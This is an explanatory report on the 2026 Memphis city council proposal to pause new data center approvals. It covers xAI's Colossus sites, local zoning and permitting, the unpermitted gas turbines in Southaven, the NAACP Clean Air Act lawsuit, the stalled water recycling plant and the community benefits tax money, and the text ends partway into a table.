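# The Memphis proposal to pause new data centers for one year (August 2026)

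## xAI's arrival in Memphis and how the city approves buildings (2024 to 2025)

In August 2026 the city council of Memphis, Tennessee, took up an ordinance to stop approving new data centers for one year while the city wrote rules for them. A data center is a building full of computer servers and their power and cooling equipment, and planners call a temporary stop of this kind a moratorium or pause. Wittenberg (2026), in *Memphis weighs data center moratorium in city Musk’s xAI calls ‘home’*, reported that the sponsor, council member JB Smiley Jr., acted after learning from social media that Elon Musk's AI company was already building a fourth data center. All thirteen council members supported the ordinance in the first vote. But in October, according to West Kentucky Star's *Memphis rejects data center moratorium in favor of 135-day review*, an 18-month version failed on a 6–6 tie and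 the council passed a 135-day halt instead.

The dispute goes back to 2024, when xAI turned an empty appliance factory into its first Memphis data center without a city council vote. Elon Musk launched the company in July 2023, and its main product is Grok, a chatbot similar to ChatGPT. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and folded it into an arm called SpaceXAI. That name had fully replaced xAI by July 6, according to the Tri-State Defender, a Memphis newspaper. The West Kentucky Star report of October 2026 calls the company SpaceXSI.

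### What an AI data center needs

Many data centers store files, run websites or keep hospital records. An AI data center mostly does arithmetic, on racks of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that first became popular for video games. Engineers use them to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers over a huge body of text, and then to run it for users. Each chip can draw several hundred watts under heavy load, according to Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*, and the operator has to remove the resulting heat.

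Colossus, xAI's Memphis supercomputer, ran on 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in September 2024. At about 700 watts each, roughly their rated maximum, the chips would draw 70 megawatts (MW), not counting cooling, networking and the rest of the servers. The city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), expected the site to need 150 MW at full capacity, enough for 100,000 homes, and a million gallons of water a day. The power and water figures appear in Michigan Public's *How Memphis became a battleground over Elon Musk's xAI supercomputer* (2024). By spring 2025, the local chamber of commerce was giving 300 MW as the full load.

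Much of the water is used for cooling, and a good deal of it evaporates, so the operator must keep adding more. Protect Our Aquifer, a local group, estimated that a million gallons is about 3% of the daily capacity of the nearest wellfield, which also supplies drinking water. Sudden jumps in power demand are also a problem. Musk told the podcaster Lex Fridman that training requires bursts of 10 to 20 MW and that "the electrical system freaks out about that."

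Large data centers often wait years for a power connection because the utility has to check that the new load won't strain the grid for other customers, and it may have to build substations first.

### The empty factory

xAI did not want to wait years. Musk has said that the company heard estimates of up to two years for a data center built from scratch, so it went looking for a vacant factory. It reportedly considered eight locations around the country.

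Scientific American cites an estimate by Cleanview, an energy-data firm, that an AI data center can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year for each megawatt. At that rate, a 150 MW site that opens twenty months early gains roughly $2.5 billion to $3 billion. The true figure for xAI was probably a good deal lower, because the estimate dates from 2026 and in 2024 xAI was using Colossus for its own chatbot rather than renting it out. Still, the value of opening early helps explain why a company would accept an old building.

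The old building was a former Electrolux plant in the Frank C. Pidgeon Industrial Park, in the southwest corner of the city. It had 785,000 square feet under one roof, on a 217-acre site that could expand by another 580 acres. It was fully air-conditioned and had a cooling tower and heavy electrical feeds. A gas-fired power plant belonging to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal utility that supplies MLGW, stood across the street. xAI leased the property from Phoenix Investors, a Milwaukee firm that renovates industrial buildings. An affiliate of SpaceX eventually bought it for $185 million, according to public records cited in CoStar News' *Musk's rocket firm buys Memphis data center for AI projects* (2026).

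The Greater Memphis Chamber, a privately funded nonprofit that serves as the region's lead economic development organization, recruited xAI. On Sunday, March 10, 2024, its president, Ted Townsend, left a conference in Austin to pitch Memphis to Musk over video from a hotel meeting room, according to The Daily Memphian's *Behind the Musk deal*. Townsend had rehearsed at least a dozen times. The Chamber later claimed in *Velocity Meets Potency* (2024) that its staff had lined up solutions and partners in under three weeks, faster than any other community.

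The Chamber said xAI picked Memphis for its reliable grid, the chance to build a water recycling plant, the Mississippi River, ample land, and the speed and cooperation of local agencies. The Chamber promotes the city, but its point about speed fits everything else known about the search. xAI also emphasizes speed on its web page *Building the Future of Intelligence in Memphis*, where it says that others had estimated 24 months and that it finished in four.

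Musk's more exact figure was 122 days "from start to finish," ending over Labor Day weekend of 2024, which puts the start in the first days of May. The Chamber says Colossus went live on August 8, "122 days after the announcement," but that can't be right, because the announcement came on June 5, only 64 days earlier. If Musk's count is accurate, the work was about a month old when the public first heard of it.

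### Who knew, and when

The public learned of xAI's project on June 5, 2024, at a press conference that the Chamber called with little notice. Yolanda Cooper-Sutton, the council member whose district includes the site, learned of it from the evening news. Other council members said they had found out that day or the night before. Mayor Paul Young and people at the utilities had already known. MLGW officials who took part in briefings had signed nondisclosure agreements.

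It is less clear how much the county's staff knew. Michigan Public lists environmental agencies among those surprised by the news. But in the Chamber's press release of the same day, the county mayor, Lee Harris, said he was delighted that the county's health department and the joint planning office had "played a significant role." Both accounts can be true if only a few people in each office knew.

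At the announcement, Townsend would not give the address, citing "global security concerns," and had no figures yet for jobs or total investment. He said xAI had been working with Memphis officials since March, according to Quartz. Two weeks later, environmental groups asked MLGW to slow down its approvals for the project (Hardiman, 2024, *Environmental groups push for transparency around xAI*).

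Boxtown, a Black neighborhood, is about a mile from the factory. Formerly enslaved people founded it in the 1860s and built its early houses partly out of leftover boxcars. An oil refinery, a steel mill, a wastewater plant and a decommissioned coal plant were already nearby. KeShaun Pearson, who grew up a few miles from the site and runs the local nonprofit Memphis Community Against Pollution, said that xAI had treated residents as "not even valuable enough to have a conversation with."

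Residents received some information, mostly after complaints and mostly from sources other than xAI. MLGW published fact sheets and took part in a community forum. ProPublica and the Memphis newsroom MLK50 reported that the Chamber held at least twelve meetings about the project, all by invitation. Residents had one chance to hear from the company in person, at a health department hearing in April 2025. Brent Mayo, an xAI executive, read a statement and left before the public comments began.

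None of this broke a rule. The Chamber argued that a private business had no obligation to ask the community first, and that seems to have been correct under the law at the time.

Officials and promoters called Memphis the company's "home," and the word was still in use when the council debated the pause. Wittenberg's August 2026 headline attributes it to xAI. The company did use the word on its web pages, but to describe the location of its computer, Colossus. One page says Memphis "is home to Colossus," and *Why we chose Memphis* says the city "offers the ideal home for our most important project yet." The Greater Memphis Chamber went further. Its *xAI Marks Its Spot in Memphis*, updated in April 2025, says in an answer about community benefits that "Memphis is xAI's home too," and in another answer that the company wants to be recognized as "Memphis-based." In September 2024, most of xAI's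 37 job listings were for positions in California.

### Who approves a building

Approval of a building like Colossus starts with zoning. Memphis and Shelby County (2010) adopted a joint Unified Development Code, which the county commission passed on August 9 and the city council passed on August 10. The code covers the city and the parts of the county outside any town, and it divides land into districts, three of which are industrial. The Employment district allows offices, research, warehousing and light manufacturing, provided they are fairly clean and quiet. The Warehouse and Distribution district is for freight operations that run around the clock. The Heavy Industrial district is for work that by its nature creates some nuisance.

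A table then shows whether each use is permitted in each district, needs special approval, or is prohibited. A blank cell means the use is prohibited. A permitted use is also called a by-right use. The owner still needs permits, and staff check the plans against the code, but elected officials don't vote on the project.

The 2010 table has rows for soft drink bottling, movie production and asbestos products, but none for data centers. It also has catch-all rows, such as "all light industrial" and "all warehouse and distribution," and a use without its own row presumably has to fit under one of those. Staff decide where it fits, and there is a hearing only if somebody appeals. In the Electrolux case, the company described the plant as "already zoned for our use," and local reporters also described the land as zoned industrial.

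How much the public gets to see depends on the kind of application. The Land Use Control Board hears planning cases before, or instead of, the elected officials. The hearing rules below, for the four kinds of application that matter most here, come from a version of Memphis and Shelby County's *Unified Development Code* later than the 2010 one.

| Application | Land Use Control Board | City council or county commission | Notice |
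|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the text of the code | Hearing | Hearing | Newspaper |
| Change of a site's zoning | Hearing | Hearing | Sign, mail and newspaper |
| Special use | Hearing | Hearing only on appeal | Sign and mail; newspaper on request |
| Administrative site plan (staff review of a layout) | None | None; appeals go to the Board of Adjustment | Mail to neighbors only on appeal |

Building permits come after zoning. According to Jaspector's guide for builders, *Memphis, TN* (2026), they are handled by the Office of Construction Code Enforcement, part of the joint city-county Division of Planning and Development. The same division handles zoning applications, and its online portal, Develop901, is used for both. So a by-right project can go from application to construction with only that division's staff involved in the process.

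A change to the law itself requires the city council to pass an ordinance, which needs a majority in three separate votes, or readings, according to Word in Black. Rezoning a single property works this way. For example, the City of Memphis' *Ordinance No. 5970*, from 2026, moves a piece of land on Swinnea Road from a residential district to a mixed-use one. It went first to the Land Use Control Board for a recommendation. If the Electrolux plant had stood on residential land, xAI would have needed a rezoning too, with a roadside sign, letters to the neighbors, two hearings and three council votes. That process probably would not have fit into 122 days.

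A request for a tax break could also have brought the project before public officials. Companies that move to Memphis typically negotiate one, which can cut their property taxes by as much as 75% for a set term. The city considered incentives for xAI, and the Chamber's announcement in June described the project as still pending approval by the Economic Development Growth Engine, the city-county agency that handles such deals. xAI then requested no incentives. Young presented this as good news because the company would pay its property taxes in full, and financially it was. But ProPublica noted that without an incentive to approve, government bodies and elected officials had nothing to review.

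Even with a hearing, Boxtown residents might not have learned much. For a special use, the code requires letters to owners within 500 feet of the property. If that radius includes fewer than 25 owners, staff widen it, up to 1,500 feet. Neighborhood associations get a notice if any part of their area is within 1,500 feet, which is less than a third of a mile. Boxtown residents would have had to see the sign or hear about it from someone who had.

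### Air, power and water

Two other agencies had a say over Colossus, though neither approves construction. The Shelby County Health Department issues air permits for equipment that burns fuel, such as the gas turbines that xAI parked beside the factory to make its own electricity. It enforces the federal Clean Air Act locally, alongside the US Environmental Protection Agency. The department would have far less to decide about a data center that drew all its power from the grid.

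MLGW, the city-owned utility, sells electricity, water and gas. By September 2024 it had seven contracts with xAI. It could approve the first 50 MW by itself, but the next 100 MW needed the consent of TVA, a federal utility that the Memphis council does not control. In practice, the need for power approval was the strongest constraint on the project, but it could only cause delay, and xAI could get around it by using turbines. MLGW was still working on the company's original request when xAI announced a large expansion, according to Mathews (2025), in *Memphis warns it may not be able to power Elon Musk’s lofty*. Mayo and Townsend presented the expansion plan, for at least a million GPUs, at a Chamber luncheon in December 2024. By then, the Chamber had set up a special operations team to give xAI what it called "round-the-clock concierge service."

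In June 2025, the Chamber mailed postcards to at least two neighborhoods with the logos of nine agencies that it said had "regulatory oversight and authority" over the site. When ProPublica and MLK50 checked with the agencies, MLGW replied that it had no regulatory authority over xAI "or any business." The state environment department said it did not oversee supercomputers, though it had issued a permit for construction and stormwater. Five others dealt with matters such as fire safety, zoning and whistleblower complaints. Only the remaining two, the health department and the federal environmental agency, had clear authority over air quality, which worried residents most.

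Bobby White, the Chamber's chief government affairs officer, wrote the postcard and conceded that he had used the word "regulatory" loosely. He also said he had been telling activists that a change in the company's behavior would depend on "changing the policy that allows for it." The council can do that by amending the code so that a given use needs more than staff approval. It considered such a change for jails in early 2026. *City Council goes virtual for Tuesday meeting*, by Dries, described an ordinance that would send every new jail, prison or detention center to the Land Use Control Board and then to the council. There was nothing comparable for data centers. When council committees held a preliminary discussion on July 7, 2026, almost two years after Colossus started up, data centers in Memphis still faced no zoning rules, the Tri-State Defender reported.

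## Expansion into Southaven, and disputes over power, water and tax money

In March 2025, nine months after Colossus was announced, xAI bought a second Memphis property, on Tulane Road in the Whitehaven neighborhood. The site is just north of the Mississippi state line, and the company soon bought more land across the line in Southaven. By August 2026, when the council took up the pause, xAI had three data centers, a large gas-fired power plant and a half-built water plant, and was involved in a federal lawsuit. Both sides of the debate cited events at these sites.

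### Three data centers and a paying customer

The first data center, now called Colossus 1, grew from 100,000 GPUs to more than 220,000. Colossus 2, on Tulane Road, has more than twice as many, according to an estimate in Scientific American. In January 2026, Musk announced that Colossus 2 was running and called it the world's first gigawatt training cluster. He planned to expand it to 1.5 gigawatts (GW) in April. One gigawatt is more than six times the power MLGW first expected Colossus 1 to need.

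The third building is an 810,000-square-foot warehouse next to Colossus 2 but in Southaven. Musk named it Macrohardrr, apparently as a joke about Microsoft. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Buys Building to Expand 'Colossus' Data Center* (2025) reports that he said it would bring the company's total to almost 2 GW. That is roughly the output of the Hoover Dam. These power figures come from Musk's posts on X, and some describe plans.

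In May 2026, SpaceX disclosed in its stock market filing that Anthropic, the rival AI company that makes the chatbot Claude, would pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, or about $3,800 per chip. The contract could bring in more than $40 billion by May 2029. Anthropic's share of Colossus 1 is 300 MW, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Removing Gas Turbines from Mississippi Data Center* (2026). In 2025, the Chamber had given the same figure as the site's full load. Grok's training had also moved to Colossus 2, so Anthropic was probably using most of Colossus 1 and perhaps all of it.

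In late July 2026 Musk announced a fourth data center, Minihard, beside Colossus 2.

### Why the company brought its own turbines

The new sites needed power sooner than the grid could deliver it. In May 2025, MLGW reported that it had discussed up to 1.1 GW of grid power for Tulane Road with xAI but had no final request to consider. At Colossus 1, the company had already avoided the wait by using gas turbines on trailers.

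A gas turbine works much like a jet engine. It burns natural gas in compressed air, and the hot, expanding exhaust spins a generator. Daniel Cohan, an environmental engineer at Rice University, called generating power with portable turbines "quick and dirty." They let the heat left in the exhaust escape, while a combined-cycle plant, such as the one TVA runs across the street from Colossus 1, uses it to make more electricity. Such a plant can be about 1.5 times as efficient, so portable turbines burn more gas for the same amount of power.

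Mayor Young wrote in a City of Memphis bulletin that, from the start, officials had wanted a commitment that xAI's power use would not reduce the capacity available to residents. In March 2026, the White House similarly asked AI companies to pledge to "build, bring, or buy" the power for their data centers. xAI signed the pledge, which is voluntary and has no enforcement mechanism.

A data center that makes its own power takes less from the grid, so other customers are less likely to pay for upgrades. But people who live near the turbines are exposed to the exhaust and noise. Frank Pallone (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called this "an unacceptable trade-off" in a letter to Musk on July 28.

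### Thirty-five turbines at Colossus 1

By June 12, 2024, a week after the public first heard of the project, xAI had at least 16 turbines at the old factory, with a capacity of 105 MW. The Shelby County Health Department took the position that temporary turbines needed no permit, without making clear which exemption applied. In January 2025 the company applied for a permit for 15 turbines. That spring, the Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit law firm, flew over the site twice and found 35. (Pallone puts the increase to 35 between June 2025 and March 2026, which seems to be a year too late.)

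On June 17, 2025, the NAACP, the civil rights organization, gave notice that it intended to sue. The health department approved the 15 turbines on July 2 and limited their emissions to about 87 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The company removed its other turbines, and by the end of the summer it was running Colossus 1 on the permitted turbines and power from TVA. It was never settled in Tennessee whether the removed turbines had needed permits.

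According to a lawyer at the Southern Environmental Law Center, the extra machines disappeared from Memphis around the time similar ones began to appear in Mississippi.

### From 16 turbines to 69 in Southaven

In July 2025 an xAI subsidiary, MZX Tech, bought a former power plant site on Stanton Road in Southaven. The company planned to build a permanent 1.2 GW plant there to supply Colossus 2 across the state line. The plant needed an air permit, and the company wanted electricity in the meantime. On July 25, xAI executive Brent Mayo wrote to the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) that xAI would bring in temporary turbines first, and that it understood this to be "allowed."

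MDEQ agreed four days later. In its reply, the agency cited existing air quality problems in DeSoto County, which includes Southaven, and "implore[d]" the company to keep emissions low. The NAACP's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026) describes both letters. The first turbines arrived on August 1.

That month, xAI's consultant told MDEQ that the company planned to use 16 turbines. There were 27 by early January 2026, and MDEQ counted 46 in May, 60 in June and 69 in July. The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026) lists each turbine's arrival date. Thirteen arrived between May 2 and May 9, about three weeks after the NAACP sued over the first ones. The 69 turbines had a combined capacity of about 1,775 MW, which made the site one of the largest power plants in Mississippi.

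This was consistent with what the company had announced in July 2025, when a senior manager described its plan for Colossus 2 as "copying and pasting" what it did at Colossus 1. Pallone thought Musk would use the method again because Musk had recently spent about $1 billion to acquire the owner of one of the world's largest fleets of mobile gas turbines.

The plant is also loud. An acoustics firm reported in March 2026 that its low-frequency noise could be four to 16 times as loud as the background in a quiet suburb, depending on the distance. In June, residents filed a class action over lost sleep and falling property values. One of them, Taylor Logsdon, told Scientific American that the noise keeps her children up at night. The company built a $7 million sound wall, but the magazine's reporter could still hear a constant drone in the neighborhood behind it.

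### Whether a power plant on trailers needs a permit

The Clean Air Act separates stationary sources of pollution, such as factories, from mobile sources, such as cars. In Mississippi, anyone generally needs a permit before building a new stationary source. Stricter rules apply if the source could emit at least 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides. The owner of such a "major" source has to install the best available pollution controls, show by modeling that the source won't push local air pollution past federal limits, and give the public a chance to comment. Mobile sources don't go through this process.

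Mississippi's air rules exempt "mobile sources" from permits without defining the term. MDEQ decided that a turbine was mobile if it stayed on its trailer and temporary if it stayed on the site for less than 12 months. In its defense, the company says it asked the regulator first and relied on the answer. William Jerome, a Southaven alderman, accepted this view. "So are they unpermitted? Yeah, but they're not illegal," he told Scientific American.

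In its notice, the NAACP argued that MDEQ had no power to grant such an exemption. Under the federal standards for gas turbines, a turbine is stationary unless it propels itself or is meant to move while it works, so even one on a parked trailer is stationary. Federal law also exempts "nonroad engines," but not engines that are subject to the turbine standards, and the Southaven machines are large enough to be subject to them. As for the 12 months, the relevant state rule has fifteen exemptions, and none is for temporary equipment. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) supported this reading in a January 2026 rule, explaining that it had regulated even portable turbines as stationary sources.

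Whether the turbines are a major source of pollution also depends on whether they are counted together or separately. The NAACP estimates that a Southaven turbine without the best controls could emit about 125 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, half the threshold for a major source. No turbine would be a major source if each were counted separately, but counted as a single power plant, they passed the 250-ton threshold within the first month.

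### Estimates of the pollution

Nitrogen oxides irritate the lungs and help form ground-level ozone, the main ingredient of smog. The American Lung Association had already given Shelby County and DeSoto County failing grades for ozone.

Because the turbines had no permits, the company didn't have to monitor their emissions as a permitted plant would. The available figures are calculated mainly from the turbine models, the manufacturers' specifications and emission rates from xAI's consultant. They show how much the machines could emit in a year, which is the legal test. Actual emissions would be lower if some machines sat idle part of the time, though the NAACP warned that older models might emit more than their specifications suggest.

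The estimates rose with the number of turbines. The figure for the complaint comes from *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026).

| Date (2026) | Turbines | Possible nitrogen oxides, tons a year | Who made the estimate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 27 | Well over 1,486 | NAACP, notice of suit | NAACP |
| April | At least 27 | About 1,700 | NAACP, complaint | Stan |
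| May | 33 | 2,508 | NAACP, request for an injunction | Scientific American |
| July | At least 60 | About 5,000 | Pallone, from an exhibit in the lawsuit | Pallone |

For comparison, the EPA's 2020 inventory lists 1,077 tons for Memphis International Airport, the largest source in the metropolitan area. The largest industrial source, a chemical plant, emitted 743 tons, and TVA's gas plant near Colossus 1 emitted 230. Pallone's figures for other pollutants included more than 7,000 tons of carbon monoxide and more than 40 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer.

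Most of the nitrogen oxides would come from turbines without selective catalytic reduction, a chemical reaction that turns nitrogen oxides in the exhaust into nitrogen and water. Fourteen of the 69 turbines have it. The other 55 use water injection, which cools the flame so that less of the pollutant forms. According to the company's consultant, the concentration in the exhaust is about 2 parts per million with the catalyst and 25 with water. At the rate permitted for the same model at Colossus 1, the fourteen turbines with the catalyst would emit about 80 tons a year in total, so nearly all of the 1,700-ton estimate came from the other 13 turbines included in it.

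The company responded that its turbines "use advanced emission control technology" and that monitoring shows the local air meets or exceeds EPA standards, according to SuperTalk, a Mississippi radio network. But a preliminary analysis of four months of data from Logsdon's own monitors found that fine particles around the house were above the EPA's daily standard about a third of the time. Neither set of readings shows how much of the pollution came from the turbines.

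### The lawsuit

The NAACP sent its notice on February 13, 2026, and filed suit in federal court in Mississippi 60 days later, on April 14. The Clean Air Act requires 60 days' notice before most suits of this kind. Some reports confuse the notice with the suit. Broadband Breakfast, for example, dated the suit to February. Konnath (2026), in *NAACP Sues Musk's XAI Over Data Center Pollution In Miss*, confirms the April date.

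The NAACP wants the court to order pollution controls, stop the company from running the turbines without permits, and impose civil penalties, which could reach $124,426 per violation per day. In May it asked for an injunction to apply while the case continued. Its motion said members were "losing sleep, spending less time in gardens, hosting family less often," according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk's xAI to Shut Down*.

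On June 15 the US Justice Department asked to join the case on the company's side and to have it dismissed. It argued that the suit threatened AI innovation and, because the military uses Grok, national security. The Pentagon's chief AI officer said in a sworn declaration that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work. Governor Tate Reeves of Mississippi warned in a letter that an injunction could disrupt the state's economy.

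These arguments concern what would happen if the NAACP won and who has the right to enforce the Clean Air Act, not whether a trailer makes a turbine mobile. The department argued that it could end the suit because the EPA, a federal agency, enforces the act.

Judge Debra Brown rejected that theory in October (Lin, 2026, *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*). Brown let the government join the case but wrote that Congress had meant to let individuals sue even when governments decline to enforce the law. On October 30, Brown denied the company's own request to dismiss the case and ruled that the plant is not a mobile source under the federal rules that Mississippi has adopted. MDEQ had told the company otherwise, but that did not bind the court, according to Stan.

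The October rulings favor the NAACP on its central point and let the suit proceed, but they do not decide the case. In August, though, the Memphis council had only the competing claims to consider.

### The removal agreement and the permanent plant

On July 30, 2026, as the first turbines were about to reach their 12-month limit, MDEQ and MZX Tech signed an agreement to remove all 69. The company could bring in no more after July 15. Most turbines have to shut down within 12 months of their arrival, and the last are due to go in July 2027. Because construction of the permanent plant was behind schedule, thirteen of the fourteen turbines with catalytic controls can run past their limits until the end of 2026, which gives the three oldest five extra months.

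The agreement also protects the company. MDEQ accepted that the turbines had not violated Mississippi's permit rules and would not do so if the company kept to the schedule. According to the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality, a turbine "will immediately cease to qualify" as mobile if the company breaks a condition that applies to it. A turbine could therefore become stationary under the agreement without any physical change. This suggests that the state used the word "mobile" more to make a deal with the company than to describe the equipment.

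Environmental groups objected that the order would permit another year of illegal pollution, according to the Memphis Flyer's *Environmental Groups Call Out SpaceXAI and MDEQ Over Agreed Order*. Forty-two of the turbines have removal dates in 2027. The schedule required the first eleven turbines to shut down in August, and Hardiman (2026) reported on August 31, in *SpaceXAI removes 11 controversial turbines from Southaven*, that they were gone.

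The permanent plant will have 41 turbines, under a permit that Mississippi issued in March 2026. More than 300 people attended the public hearing, and everyone who spoke opposed the permit. According to local news reports, nobody from the permit board came and nobody from xAI spoke. Environmental groups have challenged the permit.

With strict pollution limits, the 41 turbines should be much cleaner than the temporary ones, but they will produce less power. Their output will be about 1,200 MW, compared with 1,775 MW from the temporary fleet in July and the almost 2 GW that Musk has described for the three data centers. The company may not need all of its turbines at once, and Colossus 1 has its own supply, but the company will probably need more power from MLGW and TVA, or more turbines. The Memphis council has no authority over the Southaven plant, which is in another state.

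### The water recycling plant

Memphis takes all of its drinking water from the Memphis Sand Aquifer, a layer of water-bearing sand deep underground. A thick bed of clay above it keeps out polluted water from near the surface, but the clay has gaps. A 2023 study by the University of Memphis and MLGW counted six known gaps and 36 suspected ones. Pumping near a gap can pull shallow water down into the aquifer, so the location of pumping matters as well as the amount.

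Arsenic from the ash ponds of TVA's old coal plant is a particular concern for the shallow groundwater near Colossus 1. When TVA planned to drill its own cooling wells there in 2016, residents founded Protect Our Aquifer to oppose them, and in 2019 TVA agreed to buy water from MLGW instead. TVA says its ash has not affected the aquifer. Daniel Larsen, a University of Memphis earth scientist, noted that little up-to-date independent data exists.

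City officials asked xAI to help with a plant that would clean wastewater for industrial cooling, and the company offered to build it alone. MLGW had been planning one for years but had no money for it. Doug McGowen, who heads the utility, said xAI could find the capital faster than the city could (quoted in Wittenberg and Willson, 2026, *XAI sidelines major water reuse project as IPO looms*).

The recycling plant would take up to 13.5 million gallons a day of treated sewage from a city wastewater plant, clean it further and pipe it to Colossus 1, TVA's gas plant and the Nucor steel mill, according to the Tennessee Department of Environment and Conservation's *Fact Sheet on Water Quality State Operating Permit SOP-24025* (2025). TVA and Nucor were using drinking water at the time. xAI has requested up to 3.7 million gallons a day for Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, but Colossus 2 would not be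 connected to the recycling plant. On these figures, most of the savings at full capacity would come from TVA and Nucor, so the plant could have left the aquifer better off than before xAI arrived.

Construction began in October 2025, and the plant was supposed to open in fall 2026. In March 2026 the SpaceX executive Gwynne Shotwell promoted the company's water recycling plans at the White House. Work stopped in April, which surprised even the project manager. Musk explained on X that the company needed to finish Colossus 2 and make it "extremely stable" first.

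McGowen suggested that xAI had also misjudged the cost. At their first meeting, MLGW estimated that the plant would cost $200 million, but xAI thought it could build it for $80 million. Sarah Houston, who runs Protect Our Aquifer, told the council that finishing the plant would cost another $100 million. Anthropic's payments cover that sum in less than three days, so the company could afford it by the time the contract was public. KeShaun Pearson of Memphis Community Against Pollution suspected that SpaceX was cutting costs before its stock market listing in June. But the company's own explanation may be enough, since it had put speed first at every other stage of the project.

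The restart date also changed. In early June, company representatives told Pallone's staff that the delay would last four months, which implied a restart in August. Two weeks later, after meeting with SpaceXAI's president, Mayor Young announced that work would resume by the first quarter of 2027. WWD's *xAI commits to restarting Memphis wastewater recycling project in 2027* also reported this commitment.

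The city could do little about any of this because it had never obtained a binding promise. In July 2024, McGowen and Ted Townsend of the Chamber said that xAI was "verbally on the hook." The council could have asked for more in 2025, when the city sold the company the land for the plant. Council member Yolanda Cooper-Sutton cast the only vote against the plan in committee, according to the Memphis Flyer, a local newspaper. The land deal let the city buy the site back if xAI made too little progress, but only if construction had not begun. By the time work stopped, the company had already spent tens of millions of dollars on work at the site.

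In the City of Memphis bulletin about the halt, Mayor Young called completion of the plant "not optional" and "a requirement tied to how this project operates in Memphis." Less than a month later, Young's office acknowledged to Wittenberg and Willson that the city "cannot mandate construction" because the plant was a private development without public incentives.

At a council meeting, city attorney Tannera George Gibson called Houston's presentation "cute" and told members to rely on lawyers for information, not advocates. When members pressed the point, Gibson conceded that Memphis was depending on "goodwill and corporate partnership." Council member Jeff Warren complained that the company could have built data centers that spared the aquifer but was "in a race against time."

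### The property tax money

The city did write its tax terms into law, adopting a community benefits ordinance after public outcry over the project. The ordinance directs 25% of the property tax revenue from the company's facilities, up to $100 million, to projects in zip codes within five miles of two of the company's sites. It sets aside one percent for environmental work. Neighborhoods around the data centers would otherwise compete with the rest of the city for the reserved money. The ordinance doesn't raise the company's taxes.

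In August 2026 the council had a plan before it for the first sum, almost $3.3 million from the Colossus 1 property. These were some of the main items, as listed by the Memphis Flyer:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Home repairs | $1.4 million |
| Neighborhood cleanup | $500,000 |
| Dealing with blighted properties | $300,000 |
| Environmental monitoring, including air quality | $100,000 |
| Window air conditioners, fans, filters and air purifiers | $20,000 |

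If the $3.3 million is a quarter of one year's revenue, the city collected about $13 million from the property that year. At $3.3 million a year, it would take about 30 years to reach the $100 million limit, although revenue from Colossus 2 should make that sooner. Home repairs and cleanup are useful in a neighborhood like Boxtown with or without a data center nearby. Only the two smallest amounts clearly relate to air pollution, and the one for air conditioners and purifiers is small for an area about ten miles across.

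Southaven's mayor, Darren Musselwhite, estimated in January 2026 that the expansion could create over 100 jobs and give the city, the county and the schools roughly $60 million in extra revenue. George Payne, a Southaven alderman, said, "It's hard for any community to just say no and turn it down."

In Memphis, Pearson wanted a moratorium as well as money. The council was due to vote on the $3.3 million at the August meeting where it first considered a moratorium.

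## The fourth data center, from building permit to Musk's announcement (March to July 2026)

The building that led to the moratorium proposal, which Musk calls Minihard, is on Tulane Road in Memphis, next to Colossus 2. xAI filed for a building permit in March 2026, and local papers covered the filing at the time, but the company did not say what the building was for. Musk did not publicly identify it as a data center until July 29.

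At the August 18 council meeting, Smiley complained that neither the council nor "the community and residents" had known about the project, Wittenberg reported. Blackmore (2026), in *Memphis Wants to Hit Pause on Musk's Data Center Boom*, called it a "surprise fourth data center." The building itself should not have surprised anyone who followed local business news, but its purpose, though easy to guess, was unconfirmed, and its power demand was unknown.

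### The March permit

The Daily Memphian's *XAI files $659 million building permit* (2026) reported on March 3 that xAI had applied to the Division of Planning and Development to build on a 79-acre parcel at 5414 Tulane Road. The Memphis Business Journal had the story first, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk’s xAI plans $659M expansion at Memphis supercomputer site*. The documents described a four-story building of about 312,000 square feet, roughly 75 feet high, that would cost about $659 million. Its function was undisclosed.

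The company already owned the land. An xAI affiliate called CTC Properties bought several parcels in the 5400 block of Tulane Road for almost $80 million in March 2025, according to property records cited by WREG, a Memphis television station. So there was no land sale in 2026 to attract attention. There was probably no rezoning either, because all of Musk's existing data centers in the area are in industrial districts, according to Hardiman's *Memphis City Council to consider data center moratorium*. A building that the zoning already allows needs only staff approval, not a council vote.

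The building's price and its location beside Colossus 2 strongly suggested a data center. At $659 million, it would cost about $2,100 per square foot, far more than a warehouse or an ordinary office. The 2025 purchase, which included the land and a million-square-foot building, came to about $80 per square foot. The new building's purpose was still a guess, and readers of the March coverage could not have known how many processors it would hold or how much electricity it would use.

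The company was also open about wanting more data centers. At the White House that month, Gwynne Shotwell pledged that it would develop 1.2 GW of power for its supercomputer and "for every additional data center as well." In the remarks Teslarati quotes, Shotwell did not say how many more there would be, or where.

### The line in the share prospectus

On May 20, SpaceX published its prospectus, the document a company must issue before it sells shares to the public (Garfinkle and Oreskovic, *SpaceX finally files IPO prospectus, reveals revenue is up*, 2026). In a sentence on page 133 of the June 1 version, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), SpaceX said it expected the "next phase of expansion" at Colossus 2 to add at least 220,000 GB300 processors, a recent Nvidia model, and over 400 MW of "compute power." The sentence does not give a building, an address or a date.

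Broadband Breakfast wrote that the company was "likely referring to" the new building in Memphis. That is possible, but Macrohardrr, the warehouse across the state line in Southaven, fits the description at least as well. Musk later said that both buildings would have 220,000 GB300s. Macrohardrr would also more naturally be the "next phase," because the company bought it in 2025, before filing for the Memphis permit. A council member who read the prospectus would not have learned from this sentence that there was a fourth data center.

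The prospectus is a more useful guide to Minihard's size because it gives the number of processors and the power for three earlier clusters as well. A cluster is a group of processors wired together to work as one computer. The last column shows the power per processor.

| Cluster | Processors | Power | Days to bring online | Power per processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
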